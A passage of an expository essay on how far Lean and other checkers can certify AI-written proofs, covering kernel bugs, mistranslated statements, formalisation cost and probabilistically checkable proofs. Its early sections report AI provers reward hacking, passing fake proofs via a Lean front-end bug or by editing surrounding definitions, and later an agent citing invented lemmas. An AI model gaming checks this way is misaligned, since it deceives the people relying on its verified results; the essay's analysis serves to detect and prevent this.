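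This assurance is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If that AI-written proof exploited a kernel bug, its guarantee would be worthless. But for a false Riemann proof to get through, con-leche would need a bug that the Riemann proof exploits, the official kernel would have to wrongly accept the proof of con-leche's consistency, and nanoda and the other checkers would have to wrongly accept the Riemann proof too. This is possible in principle, but it requires much more than one missing check in one program.

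### Whether a prover would exploit a bug

A prover under enough pressure from training might learn to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving theorems. Breitner considers this worry theoretical so far. As of December 3, 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, though some publicity stunts had made it look that way.

However, some models have learned to get around the checks during training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 prover, produced at least three "proofs" that passed because of a bug in Lean's front end, the part that processes source code before the kernel checks it. A combination of a tactic and a type mismatch made Lean drop its warning about `sorry` and never send the proof to the kernel. Rute (2025), who raised the problem on Lean's discussion forum, wrote that the model had learned this trick and that it was unclear whether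 anyone had known of the bug before. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) concludes that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward".

The fake proofs in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* fit this pattern. The early checks let the model edit everything around the target theorem, including the definitions and commands before it. The model that had learned to cheat got 97.9 percent of 1,024 training problems past Lean's basic check. After the developers repaired the reward and retrained the model, it got 69.8 percent past the check.

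DeepSeek's case is a counterexample to Breitner's remark if the remark covers every part of Lean. But no wrong proof got past the kernel in either case, and neither model had to intend to deceive. Training generates an enormous number of attempts and reinforces those that pass, so it can find a loophole by accident if ordinary-looking code can reach it. Such code could not reach the kernel bug of July 2026. An agent that writes its own tactics and edits whole projects is more likely to trigger such a bug, and Kumar's file shows that current models can help build a working exploit.

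Breitner's observation is also inconclusive, because a successful exploit of an unknown bug would look like a proof. People would discover the exploit only if another checker rejected the proof, someone proved the opposite, or a mathematician tried and failed to follow the argument.

The developers who train provers can do the most to reduce this risk. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* advises them to use patched versions of Lean, inspect the list of axioms and make the check behind the reward as strict as possible. Fast external checkers make strict checking more practical than it was when DeepSeek trained its prover, but it is still hard for the largest proofs. De Moura warns that current methods of exporting and rechecking proofs do not scale to libraries of tens of millions of lines, and people in the Lean community have begun to propose libraries of a billion lines.

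## Whether the formal text says what the written text says

A kernel can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal theorem, but not that the theorem is the one a mathematician intended. Premise 4 of the argument for certification is that the two match. Showing that the intended theorem is true requires only that the formal statement match the written one, but showing that the written proof is correct also requires the formal argument to match the written argument.

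### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. The first definition below is Kevin Buzzard's example from Xena, with the name changed. The second is a corrected version.

```
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

def FermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
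```

Both compile, but the first statement is false. In Lean, ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition because a statement only has to be well formed, not true. (The second version doesn't need to say that c is positive, because aⁿ + bⁿ can't be 0 if a and b are positive.)

Someone would probably notice this mistake quickly, because a false statement can't be proved in a sound system. A prover that also looked for disproofs would find the zeros at once. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it just as it accepts a proof of the full theorem. If the translator wrote `a < 0` instead of `a > 0`, no natural number would meet the condition, and the proof would take one line. If the translator added the condition that n is a multiple of 4, the statement would be a special case that Fermat could prove.

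Errors can also come from the default values that Lean gives functions where they are undefined. For example, Lean defines 1/0 to be 0, and Mathlib's zeta function has a default value at 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the default value had been 0, the point 1 would have been a counterexample, making the formal hypothesis trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

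### Statements that need thousands of lines

To check what Alpöge's Riemann proof proves, a person has to read about twenty lines, because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and everything else the statement mentions. For other theorems, the definitions come with the proof, and a mistake in any of them changes the theorem's meaning.

The Hodge conjecture, for example, is roughly the claim that certain topological features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Stating this precisely requires the cycle class map, a function that assigns a topological feature to each of those smaller spaces. Mathlib did not have this function when Buzzard wrote in November 2026. A proposed Lean statement of the conjecture, submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, relied on more than 10,000 lines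 of code beyond Mathlib, none of which were part of a proof of the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them carefully. If each of the 26 definitions had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake would be 23 percent.

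Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does guard against definitions that leave out a group. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The statement that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and no sound checker would accept a proof of it. But the proof does not protect against a definition that is too broad. If one of the families accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove.

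Authors can guard against generous definitions by proving facts that should follow from them. For the Monster group, they could prove that it has the right number of elements, a known 54-digit number. Each test is a formal theorem that a kernel can check, but a person still has to decide which tests would be enough.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

In its release of October 6, 2026, OpenAI said it was publishing formalisations of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 percent and said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On November 12, Buzzard put the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45 percent. The two figures are compatible, since OpenAI planned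 to add code and "some Lean code" is a looser criterion than a complete certificate.

Of the 290 theorems that have code, roughly 38 (13 percent) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, in every dimension. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement already. He has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

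The corollary's statement is in OpenAI's folder of challenge files for Comparator, so a proof could pass Comparator without establishing Lech's conjecture. Someone who knew only that the paper came with code that passed would wrongly conclude that the code established the conjecture.

The three withdrawn papers had a different problem, and none had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent manuscripts used. The withdrawals are weak evidence about whether Lean code protects against such errors, because all three papers share a single mistake and more than half of all the papers had no code. Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

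### What a program can compare

A program can compare two formal statements, as Comparator does when it matches a submission against a challenge file. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for AI provers, uses trusted statements that people write in Lean, and counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. But someone has to write or read the trusted statement first, and no program can confirm that it expresses what people mean by the theorem's name.

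Comparison is harder if the two statements use different wording. A prover can test whether each implies the other, but a strong prover can show that A implies B by proving B and ignoring A. The test would then count any two theorems it can prove as equivalent, even Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2. A useful test has to limit the prover to small rearrangements, so it may miss some equivalent statements. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated measure called BEq+ for judging translated statements and reports that it correlates strongly with human judgement.

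For a new theorem there is usually no trusted formal version to compare with, so someone has to read the code. OpenAI's earlier release of ten results, in August 2026, made this easier than usual. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, it came with a list of the statements a reader should check, though these were marked "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent had reviewed them. noze adds that an error in translating a statement causes no visible failure, but produces a theorem that is true but "off target".

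### How often translated statements are faithful

Compiling is a poor guide to whether a translation is faithful. In a 2026 test, eight AI systems translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Two language models from different developers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged each translation that compiled, and a translation passed only if both accepted it. The system that could use tools and revise its work produced translations that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but translations that passed for only 57.7 percent.

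Some of those rejections were mistakes by the judges. People reviewed every rejected translation from this system and found real errors in 23.8 percent of the 227 statements. So at least about 27 percent of the translations that compiled were wrong, since the judges may also have accepted some bad ones. A system that gets very little to compile can't have a large gap between compiling and passing, so the gaps for other systems, as small as 1.3 percentage points, don't show that they translate better.

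These were single statements, which mostly rely on definitions that a library already has. The faithfulness rate is probably lower for a research paper that introduces its own definitions. The rate for steps of proofs was not much better. Human auditors found 14 to 20 percent of HERMES's translations unfaithful, even after HERMES had checked them itself.

Benchmarks for AI provers also contain such errors. In *Faults in our Formal Benchmarks*, Ammanmanchi and Bhat found defects such as missing side conditions and wrong translations in every dataset they examined. A missing condition can make a problem impossible, as in the wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, while other errors can make it trivial. Either way, a prover's score no longer measures what it should.

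The worst reported case is a project at Meta, whose researchers announced in spring 2026 that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. According to the project's paper, 56 percent of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. In algebraic geometry, Brian Nugent found that the system had apparently proved only what Mathlib already contained. These forum comments cover only parts of the library, so they don't establish an overall error rate. Still, the project's faithfulness checks, done mainly by other AI systems, evidently missed a great deal.

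### A correct formal proof of a wrong argument

Even a perfectly translated statement doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In one, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and the AI system uses the written proof to produce some proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the system must translate the whole text faithfully, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments. Success at the first task proves the theorem, but only success at the second would show that the written proof is correct.

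Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A faulty written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The second claim is wrong too, since x − 1 is negative at 0. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. It found the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof, which could look like this:

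```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factored]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The theorem is true and the formal proof is correct, but the written proof is still wrong. In a second example, the written proof was correct and the chatbot replaced it with a shorter one that used a different idea. Bastounis and colleagues explain that when a system revises its code until Lean accepts it, nothing requires it to preserve the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. The translation systems that Gui and colleagues tested with planted errors behaved in the same way.

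A correct formal proof shows that the theorem is true, so Bastounis and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that it gives no information about whether the written proof is correct. But it is weak evidence that the written argument is sound. When Lamport and Abadi rewrote their own proofs in a structured format, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true.

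Another option is to discard the written proof and translate the Lean proof back into prose. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to confirm that the new prose matches the code. One advantage is that the Lean proof is known to be correct, so any error in the new text must come from the translation.

### The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", with the fluid's velocity becoming infinite in a finite time. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the code with the paper and found differences.

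One difference is that the Lean version of Lemma 8.6 is weaker than the paper's. For a function F that repeats in two directions and has average zero, the operator N adds √2 − 1 times the derivative of F in the first direction to its derivative in the second. The lemma bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m, where N⁻¹ is the inverse of N. The paper's bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean bound uses them up to order m + 5.

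The numbers come from a short calculation. We can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) other than (0, 0). The size of the pair is |k|.

1. Applying N multiplies each wave by a number proportional to d = (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so reversing N divides by d.
2. This could cause trouble if d were very small. But d = (k₂ − k₁) + k₁√2, and multiplying it by (k₂ − k₁) − k₁√2 gives (k₂ − k₁)² − 2k₁². This is a whole number, and it is not 0 because √2 is irrational. So d is at least a constant divided by |k|, and dividing by it costs at most one factor of |k|.
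3. Taking m derivatives costs m more factors of |k|.
4. If F has s bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ˢ.

Together, these leave terms no larger than a constant times |k| to the power m + 1 − s, which is −3 when s = m + 4. The number of pairs of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. When s = m + 5, the terms shrink faster, so the total is also finite.

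So the paper's stronger bound is also correct, and the mismatch does not expose an error in this lemma. The Lean proof works with the weaker bound by using an extra derivative, which is available because the functions are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order.

The other example comes from a part of the proof showing that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. The paper bounds a certain quantity using only a measure of how large the difference between the solutions is. The Lean bound also uses a measure of how quickly that difference varies in space, and neither bound follows readily from the other. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses simpler facts about them instead.

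These examples show that the Lean code doesn't check the paper line by line. They don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about whether it is. OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers, which is a weaker claim than having formalised the proofs. A reader might still assume that the Lean code checks every lemma, and so trust the paper's stronger bound even though the code doesn't prove it.

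Finding such differences is slow by hand, but language models can help. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to Lemma 8.6 and asked for discrepancies, it reported the missing derivative in three and a half minutes. They had told the model what kind of problem to expect, so the result doesn't show how reliably it would find mismatches by itself or how many false alarms it would raise.

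### A theorem about ambiguous definitions

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they summarise as showing that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, the textbook defines n as the least natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

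The algebra is trivial, but the definition makes sense only if such an n exists. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n, so no n lacks a solution and r is undefined. A Lean translation can hide this by using `sInf`, which returns the least member of a set of natural numbers but returns 0 if the set is empty. The code then sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

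According to the theorem, if there are at least nine unknowns x₁ to xₖ, no program can decide for every such polynomial whether n exists. This is because polynomial equations can imitate computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial p for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. Then n exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding whether a program has such an input is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on one given input. No algorithm can solve even the halting problem for all programs. Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions to obtain questions at every higher level of difficulty.

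The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer, is never wrong and recognises every definition that refers to nothing, but not one that sometimes gives no answer. It also doesn't make any particular text impossible to translate, just as people can prove that particular programs stop even though the halting problem is unsolvable. An author who defines n as the least number with some property is supposed to show that such a number exists, and a translator can look for that argument in the text.

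The theorem matters less in practice because the translator can also translate the definition without knowing whether n exists, by making existence an explicit claim for someone to prove. Like `sInf`, the function `Nat.find` in Lean's library returns the least number with a given property, but it requires a proof that such a number exists. If the translation used `Nat.find` instead of `sInf`, the code would not compile until someone supplied that proof. If no such number exists, the translation contains a false claim, just as the original text does. Auxiliary constructions in general need this treatment, and it does not require the translator to solve the halting problem.

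The `sInf` example is therefore more relevant in practice than the theorem. An AI system that has to produce code that compiles may choose the function that requires no proof. A reviewer can look for functions with default values and check that the case covered by the default never arises.

### Whether OpenAI solved the intended problem

The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute unrelated to Lean. The equations can include an external force on the fluid, such as gravity, and OpenAI's proof constructs a very specific force that makes the solution blow up. The official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, allows this under option C. But most specialists had been trying to find a blow-up without any force, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

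Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that OpenAI's result answers the prize question but leaves the more important one open. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method of building such forces, defended including them, arguing that every known fluid is under some external force. On September 18, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't extend to the case without a force. Specialists now have to consider that the equations may blow up only when a force acts on the fluid.

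People can easily confuse this dispute with the one about the written proof. Someone who hears that "Lean verified the Navier–Stokes solution" may have any of three questions, each with a different answer.

| Question | What can settle it | Answer for Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal theorem proved? | A proof assistant's kernel | Yes |
| Is the written argument correct? | Expert readers, or a formal proof that follows it step by step | The Lean code doesn't settle this |
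| Is it the problem people meant? | Mathematicians in the field | Yes under the Clay Institute's wording, but not the version most specialists were working on |

A better translation would help only with the written argument. Fefferman's text includes option C, so even a faithful Lean version would allow the force.

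## How much mathematics can be fully formalised, and at what cost

During 2026, AI systems formalised some of the longest proofs in mathematics within weeks, and individual mathematicians began formalising their own papers. The usual argument for checking proofs in prose is that formalising them completely would take too long, which was a fair objection until the end of 2025.

### Formalisation by hand

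*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a 40-hour week. At that rate, a 300-page textbook would take one person about six years. Length was less of a problem. When Wiedijk compared a few texts in 2000, the formal versions were about four times as long as the informal ones, a ratio called the de Bruijn factor.

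Formalising research mathematics required teams. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack equal spheres, in 1998, but the referees could not check all of the proof. Hales then led a project to formalise it from 2003 to 2014. Georges Gonthier's team spent more than six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is about groups with an odd number of elements. Knies's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* notes that this theorem is only the first major step in the classification of finite simple groups.

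*Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023) reports that the ALEXANDRIA project formalised everything it set out to, including results by two Fields medallists, though it describes the effort per article as high.

AI systems at first made the backlog worse, because they wrote proofs faster than anyone could formalise them. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another criticise them, with Lean as the final check. In the abstract, they claim to have solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But according to a notice above the abstract, dated November 7, 2025, formalisation, partly done by hand, was taking much longer than expected, and readers should not yet take any of the proofs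 as correct.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Kevin Buzzard started a community project in 2024 to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and expected it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Claude finished a formal proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Andrew Wiles's original paper is 129 pages long, but it relies on a large body of earlier work that Claude also had to formalise.

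The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared dependency graph of theorem statements. One agent posts a statement, others usually check that it is true as written, and then an agent tries to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this review caught several false statements early. The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

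People set priorities and gave encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two other projects, one of them Buzzard's.

The model wrote about six billion output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems. Anthropic does not give a price, but at an assumed $25 per million tokens the output would cost $150,000, about as much as employing one researcher for a year or two. Smaller projects cost much less. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions for three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

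### The classification of finite simple groups

The written proof of the classification takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), published on September 3, describes how a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise Feit–Thompson and three later theorems in about seven months. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, said that a complete formal classification was still a very long way off.

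Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people, so the effort was less autonomous than the Fermat proof. The work also exposed a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems, and the formal proof uses a different argument there.

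AI systems write and review Tau Ceti, the library behind the formal statement. *TauCeti* explains that people control the roadmaps that direct the work and can raise issues about the code.

Both projects produced far more code than expected from the old de Bruijn factor of four, which would turn a 40-line page into 160 lines. The Tsinghua team wrote about 960 lines for each page of its sources, and Axiom about 2,900. Part of the difference comes from background that readers of the written pages are expected to know, and part from automatically generated boilerplate, which makes up about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof.

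### The time taken for Navier–Stokes

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work to formalise as a textbook page. On that assumption, formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, and Cook concludes that the time required has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

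That comparison overstates the speedup. The multiplier of 20 is a guess, and without it the estimate is 6,640 hours. Cook also compares hours of human labour with elapsed hours, and OpenAI does not say how many copies of GPT-6 Astra worked in parallel. The Lean proof departs from the paper in places, so it is not a formalisation of all 166 pages. Still, no group of people could have done the same work in 17 hours.

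### A mathematician who formalises his own papers

Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician whose work includes partial differential equations, describes a more ordinary use in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). He took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and says he was probably its worst student. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested having language models write the code, and within a month they had formalised two of their joint papers. More than a dozen of their colleagues have since done the same.

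Taylor now only has to read Lean, not write it well. He found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to confirm that the statements in the code match those in his paper. That is far less training than a human formaliser used to need, although Taylor had an expert collaborator and access to a frontier model.

Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A long paper on differential equations typically has five or six largely independent parts, which must fit together at the end. He and his collaborators formalise some parts along the way, and these checkpoints let them take bigger risks in the rest.

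### Searching for formal proofs of open problems

In all these projects except Navier–Stokes, the agents had a written proof to work from. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested whether AI systems could find formal proofs of open problems directly. Their strongest agent solved nine of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

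One of the Erdős problems concerns the set A of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the set B of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, no matter how large N is. The agent proved that they don't. In one run, it split the proof into four claims and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three. The agent then broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof also proved.

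Splitting did not help on many other problems. The agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that barely reworded the problem, even when instructed not to. It also left lemmas unproved because they were supposedly known results, and some of these turned out to be invented. A final check in Lean catches both failures because each unproved lemma still contains `sorry`.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also compared agents on the nine solved problems. In the basic agent, several copies of a language model work independently, each writing Lean and revising it in response to error messages. The strongest agent adds AlphaProof and a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks. The basic agent also solved all nine problems. The strongest agent cost a half to a fifth as much as the basic agent on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others.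 The comparison can't show which agent would solve more problems, because it includes only problems that the strongest agent had already solved.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives better evidence for simple agents. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 in a basic loop proved or disproved 147 of the same 492 conjectures. With a limit of $200, the best model settled 44 of a random 100. Newer models explain part of the improvement. Adamczewski also did not review the formal statements, whereas people had reviewed the statements of all 44 conjectures in the earlier study, so some of the 147 may be mistranslations that were easy to settle.

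The reported costs exclude failed attempts. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a few hundred dollars for each solved Erdős problem. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the cost per solution would be almost $12,000. For the OEIS conjectures, running Opus 4.8 cost an average of $10 for each one it settled. If every failed attempt used its full $50 budget, the cost per settled conjecture rises to about $127. This is still cheap, but Adamczewski notes that most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians.

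### What is still expensive

**Missing definitions.** Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Mathlib is mature. OEIS conjectures are convenient because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Statements such as the Hodge conjecture need new definitions before they can be formalised. This work is under way for the finite simple groups. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, not yet including the Monster, and proves their orders. Someone could test Tau Ceti's definitions by proving that they describe the same groups as these constructions.

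Checking a short proof takes little computing time compared with generating it. *Eureka* (2026), a free service that proves Lean statements, costs $0.17 per problem to run on a set of university competition problems. Generating text takes 86 percent of its running time and checking in Lean takes 9 percent. The largest proofs need more computing power, and Buzzard had to borrow a machine to compile the Fermat proof. Libraries also need maintenance, because a new version of Mathlib can break code that uses it. Tau Ceti checks for a new version every hour, and AI workers repair any code that no longer compiles.

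Reviewing a formal library is now much more expensive than generating one. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups total about 56 million lines, which would take a person reading 1,000 lines a day more than 150 years. Only the statements and definitions need a human reader, though. For the classification, these come to about 5,600 crucial lines, which would take about a week at the same pace, but only a specialist could judge them. People who want to build on the code have more to review, because every definition they use becomes part of what their own theorems mean. Anthropic acknowledges that the Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Meta textbook project, in which users later found fatal errors.

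Some arguments are hard to express formally. A topologist may write that one loop can slide past another and rely on a picture to convince the reader. A formal proof has to define the motion and show that it is continuous and that the loops never touch. This is possible in principle, but one sentence can become hundreds of lines, and the proof assistant's library may lack the tools to shorten them.

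### The two methods compared

| | Language model reading prose | Complete formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Any field, including those without a formal library | Fields with good libraries; elsewhere, someone must first write the definitions |
| Cost | From one model call to several dozen per proof | Cents for a competition problem, but billions of tokens for the largest theorems |
| What a pass guarantees | Nothing for certain, though the proof is more likely to be correct | The formal theorem is proved, barring a flaw in the checkers; the written proof may still be wrong |
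| What a failure tells you | Which step looks wrong, though this may be a false alarm | Very little, unless the system proves the opposite or the failure exposes a gap |

A failure to formalise a proof may mean only that the tool was too weak. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines. A commercial agent had failed on both papers after tens of hours.

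It therefore makes sense to screen proofs in prose before formalising them, especially when most are wrong. *LeanMarathon* cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 13 of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems (6.5 percent) were meaningfully correct. Suppose the other 187 were all invalid, and a prose checker accepted 79 percent of valid proofs and 15 percent of invalid ones, as the trained verifier of Kong and colleagues did. About 38 proofs would pass, ten of them valid. This would save about four fifths of the formalisation work but discard three correct proofs that Lean might have confirmed.

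## Certifying a long argument by checking few of its steps

Kernels checked every step of the Riemann proof, but no person could do the same for its prose version. Checking only a few steps may still reveal something about the whole argument. How much it reveals depends on how many steps have to be wrong before the conclusion fails.

### Random sampling

Suppose exactly one step of a 10,000-step proof is wrong, and a checker that never makes mistakes examines 100 steps chosen at random. It has a 1 percent chance of finding the wrong step. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to examine 9,000 steps.

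Sampling works well when errors are common. If 500 steps in a 10,000-step proof were wrong, 100 random checks would find at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. But one wrong step is enough to invalidate a proof, and a sample with no errors can't rule out an error elsewhere. If all 100 sampled steps are correct, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the steps are wrong, which still allows almost 300 errors.

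### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Random checks are much more likely to catch an error if the author first rewrites the proof so that a single error shows up almost everywhere. Sudan (2009) explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that this depends on choosing the proof's format carefully.

The usual format relies on polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. This is still true if we do all arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, which keeps the numbers small.

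A simplified example is a calculation of 10,000 steps in which each number is 1 more than the square of the previous one. The numbers are a₀, a₁, …, a₁₀₀₀₀, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime just above two million, so x has about two million possible values. The author finds a polynomial A of degree at most 10,000 with A(i) = aᵢ for every i, and publishes a table of A(x) for every x.

1. Let E(x) = A(x + 1) − A(x)² − 1. Step i of the calculation is correct exactly when E(i) = 0.
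2. Let Z(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 9,999), which is 0 exactly at the numbers from 0 to 9,999. If every step is correct, E is a multiple of Z. The author then publishes a second table for the polynomial Q with E = Z · Q.
3. If step 41 is wrong, E(41) is not 0, but Z(41) · Q(41) is 0 whatever Q the author chooses. So E and Z · Q are different polynomials. Their degree is at most 20,000, so they agree at no more than 20,000 of the two million points.
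4. The checker picks a random point r, reads A(r), A(r + 1) and Q(r) from the tables, and tests whether E(r) = Z(r) · Q(r). If any step is wrong, the test fails about 99 percent of the time.

Reading three entries thus reveals an error that 100 checks of the original steps would almost always miss. In a real system, the author also has to fix the tables before learning r, or the author could make up tables that pass. A dishonest author might still publish tables that don't come from low-degree polynomials, so the checker has to test for that. Real constructions use polynomials in several variables, which lets the checker do this test by reading a few values along random lines.

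Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, proved that anyone with a formal proof can convert it into a "transparent" one, which a checker can test in time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Their examples of proofs too large for one person included the classification of finite simple groups. A proof of length N becomes one of length about N¹⁺ᵋ, where ε can be any positive number, though a smaller ε makes checking slower. Users have to trust only the small checker, so Babai and colleagues imagined one reliable PC monitoring many supercomputers with unreliable software.

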